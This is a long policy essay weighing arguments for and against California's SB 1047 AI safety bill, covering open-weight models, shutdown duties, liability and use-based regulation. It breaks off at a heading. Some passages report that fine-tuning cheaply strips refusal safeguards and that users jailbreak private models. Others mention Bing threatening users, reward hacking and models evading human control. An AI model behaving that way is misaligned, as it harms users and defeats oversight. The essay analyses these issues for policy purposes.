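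Bengio agreed with some of this. He wrote that polls of experts were not enough to drive policy "alone", though he thought they were an important signal, much like economists' long-range predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought policymakers should ignore such surveys. They also thought much of the concern about extinction was a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should outweigh everything else. Bengio replied that the median researcher in one survey had put the chance at 5 percent, which is not tiny, and that the case for concern does not need infinite losses. His second reply is better, because the first relies on the kind of survey estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor did not trust.

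Aryeh Englander, a reader, objected in the comments on the two authors' newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that uncertainty also undermined the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. He asked how they could know that if the forecasts were so unreliable. They had promised to argue the point in a later essay, but on the evidence in this one he was right. He thought their advice to choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" should also require that the policies help if the risk is high.

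The underlying disagreement was about who had the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others. Bengio wanted "very strong evidence" before anyone concluded that there was nothing to worry about, and he appealed to the precautionary principle, which tells people to hold back from something that might do grave harm until they know more. A group of policy institutes complained that SB 1047 wrote this principle into law. In a letter published by one of them, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), they said the bill would make developers guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. They wrote the letter before the bill adopted reasonable care as its standard.

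### It distracts from harms people already suffer

Lofgren's main complaint in her letter to Wiener was that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms people could already see, including misinformation, discrimination, fake sexual images, environmental damage and lost jobs. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo still thought the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of misuse that was already happening, such as scams. In TIME, Ng warned Newsom against "fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms" and praised a Senate bill on deepfake pornography and federal guidance on fake product reviews.

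This claim can be true even if the catastrophe is quite likely. Legislators and the lawyers in an attorney general's office have limited time. A public fight about catastrophe may leave nobody with the energy to pass a dull bill on hiring software, though the people that software treats unfairly are real and easy to find.

Wiener replied to Lofgren that Congress often combines related proposals into one large law, but California's Legislature considers bills one at a time, and about thirty other AI bills were still pending. He listed nine, on subjects including fake sexual images, election deepfakes, discrimination by automated systems and the labelling of AI-generated content. Some of the companies opposing SB 1047 opposed these too. Newsom signed several of the nine that September, including bills on election deepfakes and labelling. SB 1047 did not stop the Legislature from dealing with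 present harms, though it may have slowed some of the bills that failed.

Bengio had heard the same objection from people who worked on human rights. He answered that nobody tells campaigners to stop talking about climate change because it might hurt the fight against child labour. He thought both groups wanted the government to protect the public and should be allies. His hope is reasonable, but it doesn't help a legislator decide which bill to pass first.

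The industry association Chamber of Progress (2024) also told the Senate Judiciary Committee, in a March 11 letter, that it wanted laws on "specific harms". It said the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running out of control. There was a good point behind the mockery. The early version of the bill made developers decide before training whether a model might have a hazardous capability, and they would have had to guess because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Later versions largely fixed this by moving the assessment to the stage before release.

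### Does a law have to wait for evidence?

In September 2024, seventeen researchers, including Li and Narayanan, turned the critics' demand for evidence into a general position on AI policy in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They noted that experts disagreed about which risks mattered most and whether and when they would occur. In the version on the website of RegLab, a Stanford research group, they warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They recommended more research, more openness from developers and better monitoring of AI in use.

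Newsom made a similar argument in his veto message, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that waiting may not produce the evidence. Much of it belongs to companies, which decide what to publish. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can turn up in court. If companies have good reasons not to look for a danger or write it down, the lack of evidence is a weak reason to think the danger doesn't exist.

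Casper and colleagues divided regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accepted that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information.

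SB 1047 had both process rules and substantive rules. At least eight of the fifteen process rules that Casper and colleagues proposed resemble something in the bill, including internal risk assessments, shutdown procedures, incident reports, redacted public documents and whistleblower protections. By their argument, a lack of evidence was a reason to pass these parts. But the bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a substantive rule, and by the same argument critics could reasonably have asked lawmakers to wait for more evidence before passing it.

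Casper and colleagues also thought process rules do almost no harm, because the worst outcome would be some unnecessary paperwork. That understates the burden of SB 1047, which would have required outside audits every year and allowed large penalties if a violation led to harm. Still, the two camps were closer on reporting than the public argument suggested. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more transparency, and Lofgren and Eshoo called the public reporting requirements a positive change and supported protecting whistleblowers.

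The harshest part of Casper and colleagues' paper is a comparison with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for decades used calls for more research to delay regulation. They printed three quotations with the subjects blacked out and asked readers to guess the source of each. One came from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Newsom.

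The game shows only that the wording is similar. The passage they took from the Newsom letter closely matches one in Lofgren's letter to Wiener, where she was discussing open models. She cited a federal report from the month before that recommended monitoring those models without restricting them, so she was using evidence, whether or not she read it correctly. Tobacco companies were also disputing a harm that had already killed large numbers of people, while nobody had yet died in the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The comparison works better as a warning about who holds the evidence. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers, including Li, had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the paper did not disclose those ties.

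After the veto, the experts whom Newsom asked for advice, with Li among their leaders, defined evidence broadly in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They included predictions based on modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Under that definition, there can be evidence for a harm that has never happened.

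### What a rule has to prevent to be worth its cost

Whether a rule against an unproven harm is worth its cost depends partly on how likely the harm is. Suppose a rule costs C a year, including any benefits people lose because of it, and prevents a share r of a harm worth H. If the harm has a probability p each year, the rule prevents an average annual loss of p × r × H, so it breaks even when p = C / (r × H).

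The figures below are illustrative and are not estimates of the real cost or effect of SB 1047. They are based on the assumption that the rule prevents a tenth of the harm.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Size of the harm | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500 million | 20% |
| $10 million | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | $50 billion | 20% |

The smaller harm equals the bill's damage threshold. The larger one is equivalent to a few thousand deaths, since American regulators commonly value each prevented death at more than $10 million.

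In the middle row, the rule is worth its cost if the catastrophe would otherwise happen on average once in 500 years. A harm that rare would almost certainly remain unproven, meaning nobody had seen it happen, for the whole life of the law. So the fact that a harm has not happened cannot settle whether to legislate. But the other rows are just as awkward for the bill's supporters. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, the same catastrophe has to be a hundred times more likely, or 20 percent a year, to justify it, and no supporter had published an estimate near that.

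The argument about probabilities was therefore partly an argument about how much damage the bill would do. Two legislators could agree that the yearly chance was 1 percent and vote differently, because one expected some paperwork for a few rich companies and the other expected developers to stop releasing open models. Lofgren thought the shutdown requirement alone would "decimate" the businesses built on AI models. Anyone who believed that would need a very high probability to justify the bill, and could fairly say that the evidence fell short. Bengio, who called the bill's requirements light, could support it at a much lower probability.

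The share of harm prevented matters just as much, though people argued about it less. If the rule stops only 1 percent of the harm, the break-even probability rises to 2 percent in the middle row and passes 100 percent in the other two, where the rule would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain. Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar argument when they said that developers in other states could release the same models and Californians could download them. They preferred federal controls on the physical equipment needed to make weapons. This objection was stronger than calling the misuse speculative, because it would count against the bill even if the danger were real.

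A legislator can use the formula without knowing the probability. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* suggested averaging over a range of estimates, for instance from a poll of experts. If a legislator thinks 1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally plausible, the average is about 0.5 percent, which is enough in the middle row. But nearly all of this average comes from the higher guess, so anyone who can get an alarming number onto the list can raise the result, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor feared.

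American courts have long used similar reasoning to decide negligence cases. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care also comes from negligence law. A judge applying it might have had to decide how likely a catastrophe had looked before the model's release, with no better statistics than the Legislature had.

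## Would the bill have held back open models?

The greatest harm that critics predicted was the loss of open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests, block users or withdraw the model. A company that publishes its weights loses that control because anyone can copy the files, run them on another computer and alter them. SB 1047 would have required developers to take care to prevent misuse, but developers of open-weight models cannot monitor or shut down the computers on which people misuse them.

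Many people used open models. Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2024) in August that Llama 3 had been downloaded 20 million times since April. Start-ups and universities that could not afford to train a large model could adapt an open one cheaply. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* gave an early count of more than 600 modified Llama 3 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The Alliance, whose members included Meta and IBM, also argued that open weights make AI safer because outsiders can look for weaknesses in them.

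### Why safeguards do not survive release

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a bomb or a cyberattack. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024), who co-wrote an influential paper on fine-tuning, showed how easily other people can undo this kind of training. His example was the Chinese model Qwen 2, which called detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang a complete lie when a user asked about them. A group outside the company fine-tuned a copy for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version answered that China had detained an estimated one million or more people. The same method can remove a refusal to discuss explosives. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the safeguards on the leading open models of the day could be stripped in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

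Some of the bill's supporters saw the problem too. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had spent 3 × 10^25 operations on it, nearly a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) compared this with how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model. According to leaked figures that the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training text. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of changes, and its remedy was to let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027.

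These examples are about which requests a model refuses. A few hours of fine-tuning can remove a refusal, but it is unlikely to teach a model virology that it never learned. A developer can therefore learn much of what a stranger could do with its weights by removing the safeguards from a copy and testing it. The final bill required something close to this, since the tests in the safety protocol had to account for the removal of safeguards.

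If the stripped copy were of no real use to an attacker, the developer could release the weights and cite its test results as evidence of care. If the copy were a great help, the developer could not rely on any safeguard, and releasing the weights would be hard to defend. The bill would then have restricted dangerous open models much more than harmless ones, provided that tests could tell them apart. Amodei had told the Senate a year earlier that the science of testing was in its infancy, so developers of borderline models would have had to guess which kind they had.

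### The "kill switch"

Li argued that the full shutdown requirement would "devastate" the open-source community, because developers would hesitate to build on a program if they feared that someone might delete it. She said it would also hurt computer science students, who learn by studying open-weight models.

Her argument depends on a shutdown reaching the copies that people have downloaded. A copy on a student's own computer would keep working whatever the developer did to its servers. Only customers who use a model through a company's servers risk losing it overnight, and they run that risk with or without a law. Even a court order to delete a model, which the June text allowed, would not have erased the copies on other people's machines.

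The bill's text changed twice between early June and the end of August, and the scope of the shutdown duty depended on the version.

| Version | What a developer had to be able to stop | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers that the developer or a computing-cluster operator controlled | Exempt if people got the model under a standard licence |
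| June 20 until the August amendments | Training; "a covered model"; derivatives controlled by a developer | Unclear |
| Final text | Training; covered models controlled by a developer; derivatives controlled by a developer | Exempt |

The first version of the bill included a licence exemption to protect open models, but its wording was convoluted, and the Chamber of Commerce complained that it was hard to interpret. The committee replaced it with a shorter definition, which created a new ambiguity.

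On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the duty in the bill's second version applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not". Wiener had written that it applied only to models within the developer's control. The bill's wording gave the firm's reading some support, because the phrase about control followed "derivatives" and not "a covered model".

But the same text defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, and developers had to be able to stop only the derivatives they controlled. A downloaded file is an unmodified copy, so on this reading "a covered model" meant the original on the developer's own machines. However, an exact copy of a model trained with 10^26 operations is also, in ordinary English, a model trained with 10^26 operations, so it fits the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative.

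Andreessen Horowitz noted in its letter that courts interpret ambiguous wording by looking at a law's purpose and legislative history. The committee had written that developers needed shutdown powers only for "rogue models they themselves control", and that the models people download would "not contain an immutable kill switch", so a court would probably have sided with Wiener. The firm had found a real flaw in the drafting, but it presented the worse reading as the only one. Brookings also called the June wording ambiguous, and added that critics had misdescribed earlier versions that were clearly limited to models under the developer's control. The August amendments settled the question by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" as well.

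The firm also objected that a developer could not know before training whether its model would be covered, so every developer would have to build in a kill switch. This is unconvincing, because training at that scale costs more than $100 million and a developer must plan it in advance. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch like a back door in encryption software. That assumes the switch is code inside the model, but the committee had said that a developer could instead build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model. In practice, this could mean being able to turn off the servers.

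### The duty to prevent misuse

The critics had a better argument in a part of the bill that they quoted less often. The final text's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm extended to the risk from derivatives, including copies that the developer did not control. (The apparent drafting error in the definition of derivatives might have excused cheap fine-tuning on a literal reading, but few company lawyers would have relied on it.)

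In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), Ng argued that a team might release a model with safeguards it honestly thought reasonable. A few years later, after views on AI had changed, "some aggressive prosecutor" might persuade a jury that the safeguards had not been reasonable. Since developers could not predict the verdict, Ng expected some to keep their best work private. He also thought open-source contributors with no revenue would suffer most because they could not pay for lawyers and auditors.

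The last point is weak. Contributors without revenue do not spend $100 million on training, and the main duties fell on those who did. The bill could have harmed these contributors indirectly, by leaving them with fewer large models to adapt. Ng also quoted the bill misleadingly. To show that developers would have to prevent misuse of "all covered model derivatives", he put an ellipsis where the June text has "controlled by the developer", the words that mattered most to open-source developers.

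His worry about hindsight is more serious. Courts are supposed to judge care by what a person could have known at the time, but jurors who have just heard about a disaster may find that difficult. Open release makes this problem worse. If criminals misuse a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can close their accounts, strengthen the safeguards and show the jury how quickly it acted. A company that has published its weights can do little except warn people. The same standard would therefore have exposed an open developer to more legal risk, even though the bill did not single out open models.

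If a company had spent $200 million on the computing for an open model, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, which a large company could absorb. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages, and a cyberattack had to cause at least $500 million in damage to meet the bill's threshold. The company could have avoided this risk completely by keeping its weights private. Its users would have lost more from that decision than the company, since most of them pay nothing for the model. When a company carries the legal risk of a release and other people get most of the benefit, even a small risk may be enough to stop the release.

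Howard pointed out that a rule on releasing weights would barely affect the companies that sell access to private models. OpenAI had released few significant language models for years, he wrote, and Anthropic and Google had not released their best ones. Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill favoured closed models, complaining that it contained "no specific benefits or protections" for open ones, only an advisory committee on open-source AI whose guidelines courts might later treat as evidence of what was reasonable. The bill did protect open models, because it limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control. The worry about guidelines was fair, though the Frontier Model Division, which the committee was to advise, was dropped from the bill two weeks later.

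Howard's main argument concerned the bill's definition of an AI model, which was based on the model's ability to influence its surroundings. He thought a newly trained language model, which only predicts missing words, might fall outside that definition, in which case the bill would cover almost no large models. If lawmakers or courts stretched the definition to include such models, he argued, the bill would block all large open models, because nobody can control what happens to weights after release. A court probably would not have read the definition so narrowly. The claim about open models is too strong, since the bill banned only releases that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer with good evidence that its model was harmless even without safeguards could still have published it.

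The AI Alliance wanted lawmakers to limit developers' obligations to situations where they had control. The August amendments did this for the shutdown requirement. Doing it for misuse as well would have removed nearly all the legal risk of open release, but a company could then have escaped responsibility for a dangerous model by publishing it, which cannot be undone.

### The replies from the bill's supporters

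At a July event at Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds start-ups, Wiener said he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. He had told Andreessen Horowitz that he had amended the bill to protect open models. His answer to the complaint about shutdown was good, and the August text strengthened it, but his answer did not address the legal risk of releasing weights that other people might misuse.

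Bengio (2024) addressed that risk in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a reply to Li that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He said that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in every circumstance. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the model was already public and "we can never go back". He wrote that for open models far more advanced than those of 2024, complying with the bill would take much more than a line in the terms of service.

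Bengio therefore partly agreed with the critics' prediction. He expected the bill to make some open releases harder, and he thought it should. He reasoned that a company can still publish a model after six months of testing, but cannot take it back once it is published. Researchers and small firms go without the model in the meantime, and Bengio did not try to estimate how much they would lose.

### Lee's middle position

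For his July 2024 article in Understanding AI, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee interviewed both sides. He found that some of the critics were attacking provisions Wiener had already removed, but that they were right about the main point, that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open models. Whether that was bad depended on how dangerous the models were. Lee pointed out that Hendrycks, whose group had sponsored the bill, saw an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk. Someone who believes that would want strict rules and would not want companies to give away the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, told Lee that if it stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

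Lee thought the bill would do more harm than good if the dangers were more ordinary. A criminal can fill a truck with fertilizer and diesel fuel and turn it into a bomb, but truck manufacturers don't have to certify that this will not happen. People might well use a future open model in a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, but others might use it to find and fix security flaws, and the defenders might gain more than the attackers. Lee was not sure that a company could raise this in its defence. He expected lawyers to advise caution when one possible reading of a law could cost the company millions.

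Lee was writing about the version of the bill that required reasonable assurance. Reasonable care replaced that standard a month later and would have given companies a better chance of making this argument, because courts in negligence cases can weigh the value of an activity against its dangers. If the precaution were to withhold a model, a court could weigh everything that users would lose without it. A company would still not have known the outcome until a court had ruled.

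He also questioned how many models the bill would reach. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, the strongest open model up to that time, and had trained the largest version with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. Lee described three possible futures:

- Developers learn to build better models without spending more than $100 million on training. The bill then covers few models or none.
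- Training becomes so expensive that no company can afford to give its best model away. Large open releases end without any help from the bill.
- Costs pass $100 million but remain within Meta's reach. The bill could then split the market into strong private models and much weaker open ones.

Lee thought there was a good chance of the third. His version of the critics' case is more useful than Li's because he predicts who would stop releasing what, and under which conditions. It is weaker on the danger itself, because he wrote mostly as if the alternatives were existential risk and everyday crime, while several of the bill's harms, such as an engineered pathogen, lie in between. The comparison with trucks works less well for these harms, since a virus that spreads by itself could kill thousands of people more easily than a single truck bomb could.

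### Marginal risk and the federal report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had studied the same question on President Biden's orders. In its July 2024 report on open weights, it considered the marginal risk of publishing them, meaning the risk added beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success with a search engine, 1.5 percent with a closed model and 1.6 percent with an open one. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is then 0.1 percentage points, even though the open model adds 0.6 points over the search engine.

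In its report, the NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Lofgren cited this federal report against SB 1047, and it supported her view that nobody had shown open models to be dangerous enough to restrict. But the agency had examined restrictions on publishing weights, whereas much of SB 1047 consisted of testing and reporting duties that would have produced the evidence the agency wanted. The report therefore counts against the bill's ban on risky releases much more than against the rest of the bill.

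SB 1047 also measured marginal risk from a different starting point than the NTIA did. In the bill's final text, the exclusion for publicly available information did not count other covered models as public sources. Suppose one company had already published a covered model and a second wanted to publish a similar one. By the NTIA's method, the second release would add almost no risk. Under the bill, the second company could not have relied on this exclusion and, if harm followed, would have had to argue that its own model had not materially enabled it. The Legislature had a good reason for the stricter rule, since otherwise each developer could have excused itself by pointing to the others.

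### What has happened to open models since

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can observe its effect on open models. Developers kept releasing them in 2025, and some of the most important releases came from China. In January, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and claimed that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. According to the company, the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million in computing. SB 1047 would not have covered a model that cheap, wherever its developer was based. This looks like the first of Lee's futures, in which good models stay below the bill's threshold.

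OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the level the company treats as high risk. The test closely resembles what SB 1047 would have required of a covered model, and it did not stop the release. This is only one case, and OpenAI was again judging its own product by its own standards.

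Even without the bill, Meta became more cautious about open models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread AI's benefits and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. If SB 1047 had been in force, critics would probably have blamed it for the change. Safety may not have been Meta's only reason, since private models also bring in money from customers.

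There is some evidence that regulation can make a company withhold weights. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta were keeping AI products out of the European Union because of its rules. Apple's complaint was about a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, and did not involve open weights. Meta released a version of Llama that could process images elsewhere, but refused to license it to people and companies based in the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. Press reports traced the dispute to privacy law and the use of Europeans' data in training, so it was not a reaction to the EU's AI Act.

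SB 53, a later California law, would be a poor test of the prediction because it lacks the two parts of SB 1047 that defenders of open models feared, the shutdown duty and the ban on risky releases. It does require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

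## Should the law govern uses instead of models?

Many opponents of SB 1047 said they accepted regulation of AI in principle but thought the bill put its duties on the wrong people. They preferred use-based regulation, which sets rules for particular applications of AI and for those who deploy them. SB 1047 was model-based: it bound the companies that train general-purpose models, whatever other people later did with them. Newsom used a version of this argument in his veto message. The argument does not depend on the harms being speculative, because someone could accept every forecast in Amodei's testimony and still think that the law should deal with attackers, laboratories and power companies rather than AI developers.

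### The motor and the blender

The best-known example of this argument is the electric motor in Andrew Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). Ng distinguished a technology, which people can apply to many problems, from an application, a specific product "designed to meet particular customer needs". An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, electric car, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argued that if a law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. There might be fewer guided bombs, but there would be no blenders or dialysis machines either. By contrast, a regulator can work out what makes a blender dangerous, and can ban whole classes of application, such as certain munitions.

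He repeated the example in TIME in late August and added that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack into a bank.

Ng used the example to argue that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that a motor maker should not be blamed if a stranger uses the motor in a bomb. The second claim is easier to check, because it depends on what the bill required.

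### Liability for other people's misuse

Li had made a similar complaint in Fortune, writing that no developer could predict every possible use of its model. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied in an open letter that the bill did not ask developers to do so. He said it named a few severe harms and required reasonable safeguards against them rather than complete protection. He added that companies had already promised much of this in talks at the White House and in Seoul, and that Li had proposed no other way to deal with such harms.

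Marcus's description fits the final text better than the June version, which required "reasonable assurance". His last point is weaker, since a critic can be right about a bill's faults without having a better one to offer.

Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, at first thought the bill was ill-conceived but changed his mind as legislators amended it. In *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, he explained that developers would have to take the care that people expect of "a normal organization in their situation" when it faces a known risk of at least $500 million in harm. They would not have to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution.

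The law in Ng's example was therefore much harsher than the bill.

| | The motor law Ng imagined | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Any harm | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparable harm |
| Who is liable | Every motor maker | Developers of models above the computing and cost thresholds |
| What the maker must have done | Nothing except make the motor | Failed to meet a duty, chiefly reasonable care |
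| Part the product played | Any part | Caused or materially enabled the harm |

In TIME, Ng credited the amendments with removing the perjury penalty and adding dollar thresholds. He did not mention the change to a reasonable care standard, and he still objected that no provider could guarantee against misuse.

Werbach conceded that the standard left developers uncertain, since even those who did their best would have had no clear-cut rules to follow. He could also imagine a court reading the bill too strictly. Still, he thought the danger of having no law was greater.

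### "AI safety is not a model property"

Ng took his claim about knowledge from Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 newsletter essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that people cannot ask whether an AI system is safe until they have specified who is using it and where.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was phishing. A criminal asks a model for an email telling an employee that a deadline is close and that she should open the attached file. Managers send such messages every day, and nothing in the text is malicious. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that accepted such requests would help some criminals, but it would be useless for ordinary office work if it refused them all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences have to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person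 or a machine wrote the message.

They applied the same reasoning to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. A bioterrorist's questions would mostly be about synthetic biology in general, so to be sure of not helping, a developer would have to make the model refuse all bioengineering questions. They wrote that much of the relevant information was already online, and that the difficult parts were getting materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result.

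The phishing case is convincing, but SB 1047 was not about ordinary phishing or propaganda. Of the three examples, only biological weapons were clearly among the bill's harms, and there the argument depends on the words "to be sure". A developer who only wanted to reduce the danger could refuse a narrower range of requests and accept that some attackers would get through. The two scholars came close to this point. They originally listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to detect consent. They answered in a footnote that refusing to generate any nudity was still a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write any emails.

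The same comparison applies to biology. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten million people ask a model honest questions about biology and ten people want to make a weapon. A filter that stops 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly stops 0.1 percent of the others would block nine attackers and about 10,000 honest users. That would be foolish if the attackers only wanted to send phishing emails, but it could be worthwhile if each had some real chance of starting an epidemic. Whether the filter is justified depends on the size of the harm, even though the model has no more information about the user's purpose in one case than in the other.

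Narayanan and Kapoor saw some use in testing models and training them for safety. They wanted testers to look for early warnings of what attackers could soon do, so that others could prepare defences. But they criticised policymakers for seeking the amount of training computation at which a model becomes risky enough to justify intervention. They said policymakers had settled "rather arbitrarily" on 10^26 operations, the figure in SB 1047.

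Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the place where people use it. He thought blanket statements ruling out either were unhelpful. This position is modest, and the phishing example does not seem to contradict it.

### How far a model resembles a motor

A motor maker loses control of the motors it sells, as a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps control and can watch what people ask of it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this monitoring was much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look back over hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each one alone. They proposed that the law require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards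 for monitoring and reporting misuse. The most capable private models are usually hosted by their developers, so the proposal would have bound some of the same companies as SB 1047.

This kind of control is incomplete. Ng pointed out that users regularly trick private models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent, and that Anthropic researchers had published one such method that was hard to defend against. This is a good reason not to require a guarantee against misuse, but the law could still reasonably require precautions, because a careful company can make misuse slower, riskier and easier to detect.

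A motor is also easier for its buyer to test than a model is. A blender company can put a motor on a bench and measure its speed and heat. A bank that builds a customer service tool on someone else's model can check that the tool answers mortgage questions correctly, but it has no reason to check whether the model could help a user make a virus, and it may not have the expertise. It also cannot inspect the training data or try a version without safeguards. In many cases of misuse, no other company's product would be involved, only a person typing questions into a general-purpose chatbot made by the model's developer.

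*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same division in safety engineering. Engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, for example by testing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Work on the largest models is mostly upstream, concerned with dangers not tied to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Ng's rule would limit the law to downstream checks, and checking a mortgage tool would not reveal those dangers.

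Narayanan and Kapoor, however, gave a reason to distrust developers' own tests. A developer that finds its model says offensive things can fix the problem and avoid bad publicity, but one that finds criminals could use its model for hacking may have no fix. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for hackers, so it is better off not testing for that risk. They therefore wanted outsiders to lead the testing. Their reasoning can support a legal duty to test, because companies are least likely to volunteer for the tests that could embarrass them most. It also shows a weakness in SB 1047, which left the tests largely to developers and used auditors to check that they had complied.

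Marcus compared AI with medicines, aircraft and cars, whose makers have to meet safety standards. The comparison partly supports each side. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft's engine separately from the aircraft, which is very close to regulating the motor, but drug regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, so they regulate a use. An aircraft engine also has one purpose, so a regulator knows what to test it for, while nobody can list the purposes of a language model. SB 1047 dealt with this by listing harms instead of uses.

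AI systems also differ from motors in that a motor does not decide to do anything. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their argument mainly to misuse by people, and said that it applied "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its task in a way its designers did not intend. In the phishing case the model does not know the user's purpose, but that is not the problem when an AI agent does something harmful that no user wanted.

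### Are the harms already illegal?

Andreessen Horowitz made a legal version of Ng's argument in its August letter to Wiener. The firm cited federal statutes against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It argued that the law should penalise "bad conduct", and that repeating these prohibitions for AI would bring "little marginal benefit".

The deliberate attacks listed in the bill were already crimes. But criminal law prevents attacks mainly through fear of punishment, and people who want to cause mass death are among the least likely to fear it. Aum Shinrikyo's members carried out sarin attacks in Japan knowing that murder was illegal. Hackers who work for a hostile government, or from its territory, have little reason to expect an American trial. Governments do not rely on punishment alone for harms of this size. In the United States, dealers in explosives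 need a licence, and laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government. These rules apply to people who mean no harm because those people handle materials an attacker needs.

The critics can reply that explosives and dangerous pathogens have few ordinary uses, while a language model has millions. That is why Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical equipment for making weapons. Such controls make sense for biological weapons, since an attacker needs laboratory supplies however good the instructions are. They do little against cyberattacks, because a hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, which governments are not going to restrict.

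Andreessen Horowitz's own letter also shows that existing law reaches the attacker much more than the developer. Wiener had claimed that developers were already liable under ordinary law. The firm answered that their liability was "limited", since a contract between developer and user governs most software, and courts then tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. The firm had a good case that the bill would create new liability. But if existing law does little to make developers careful, it isn't much comfort that it covers these harms.

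### The case for rules on developers

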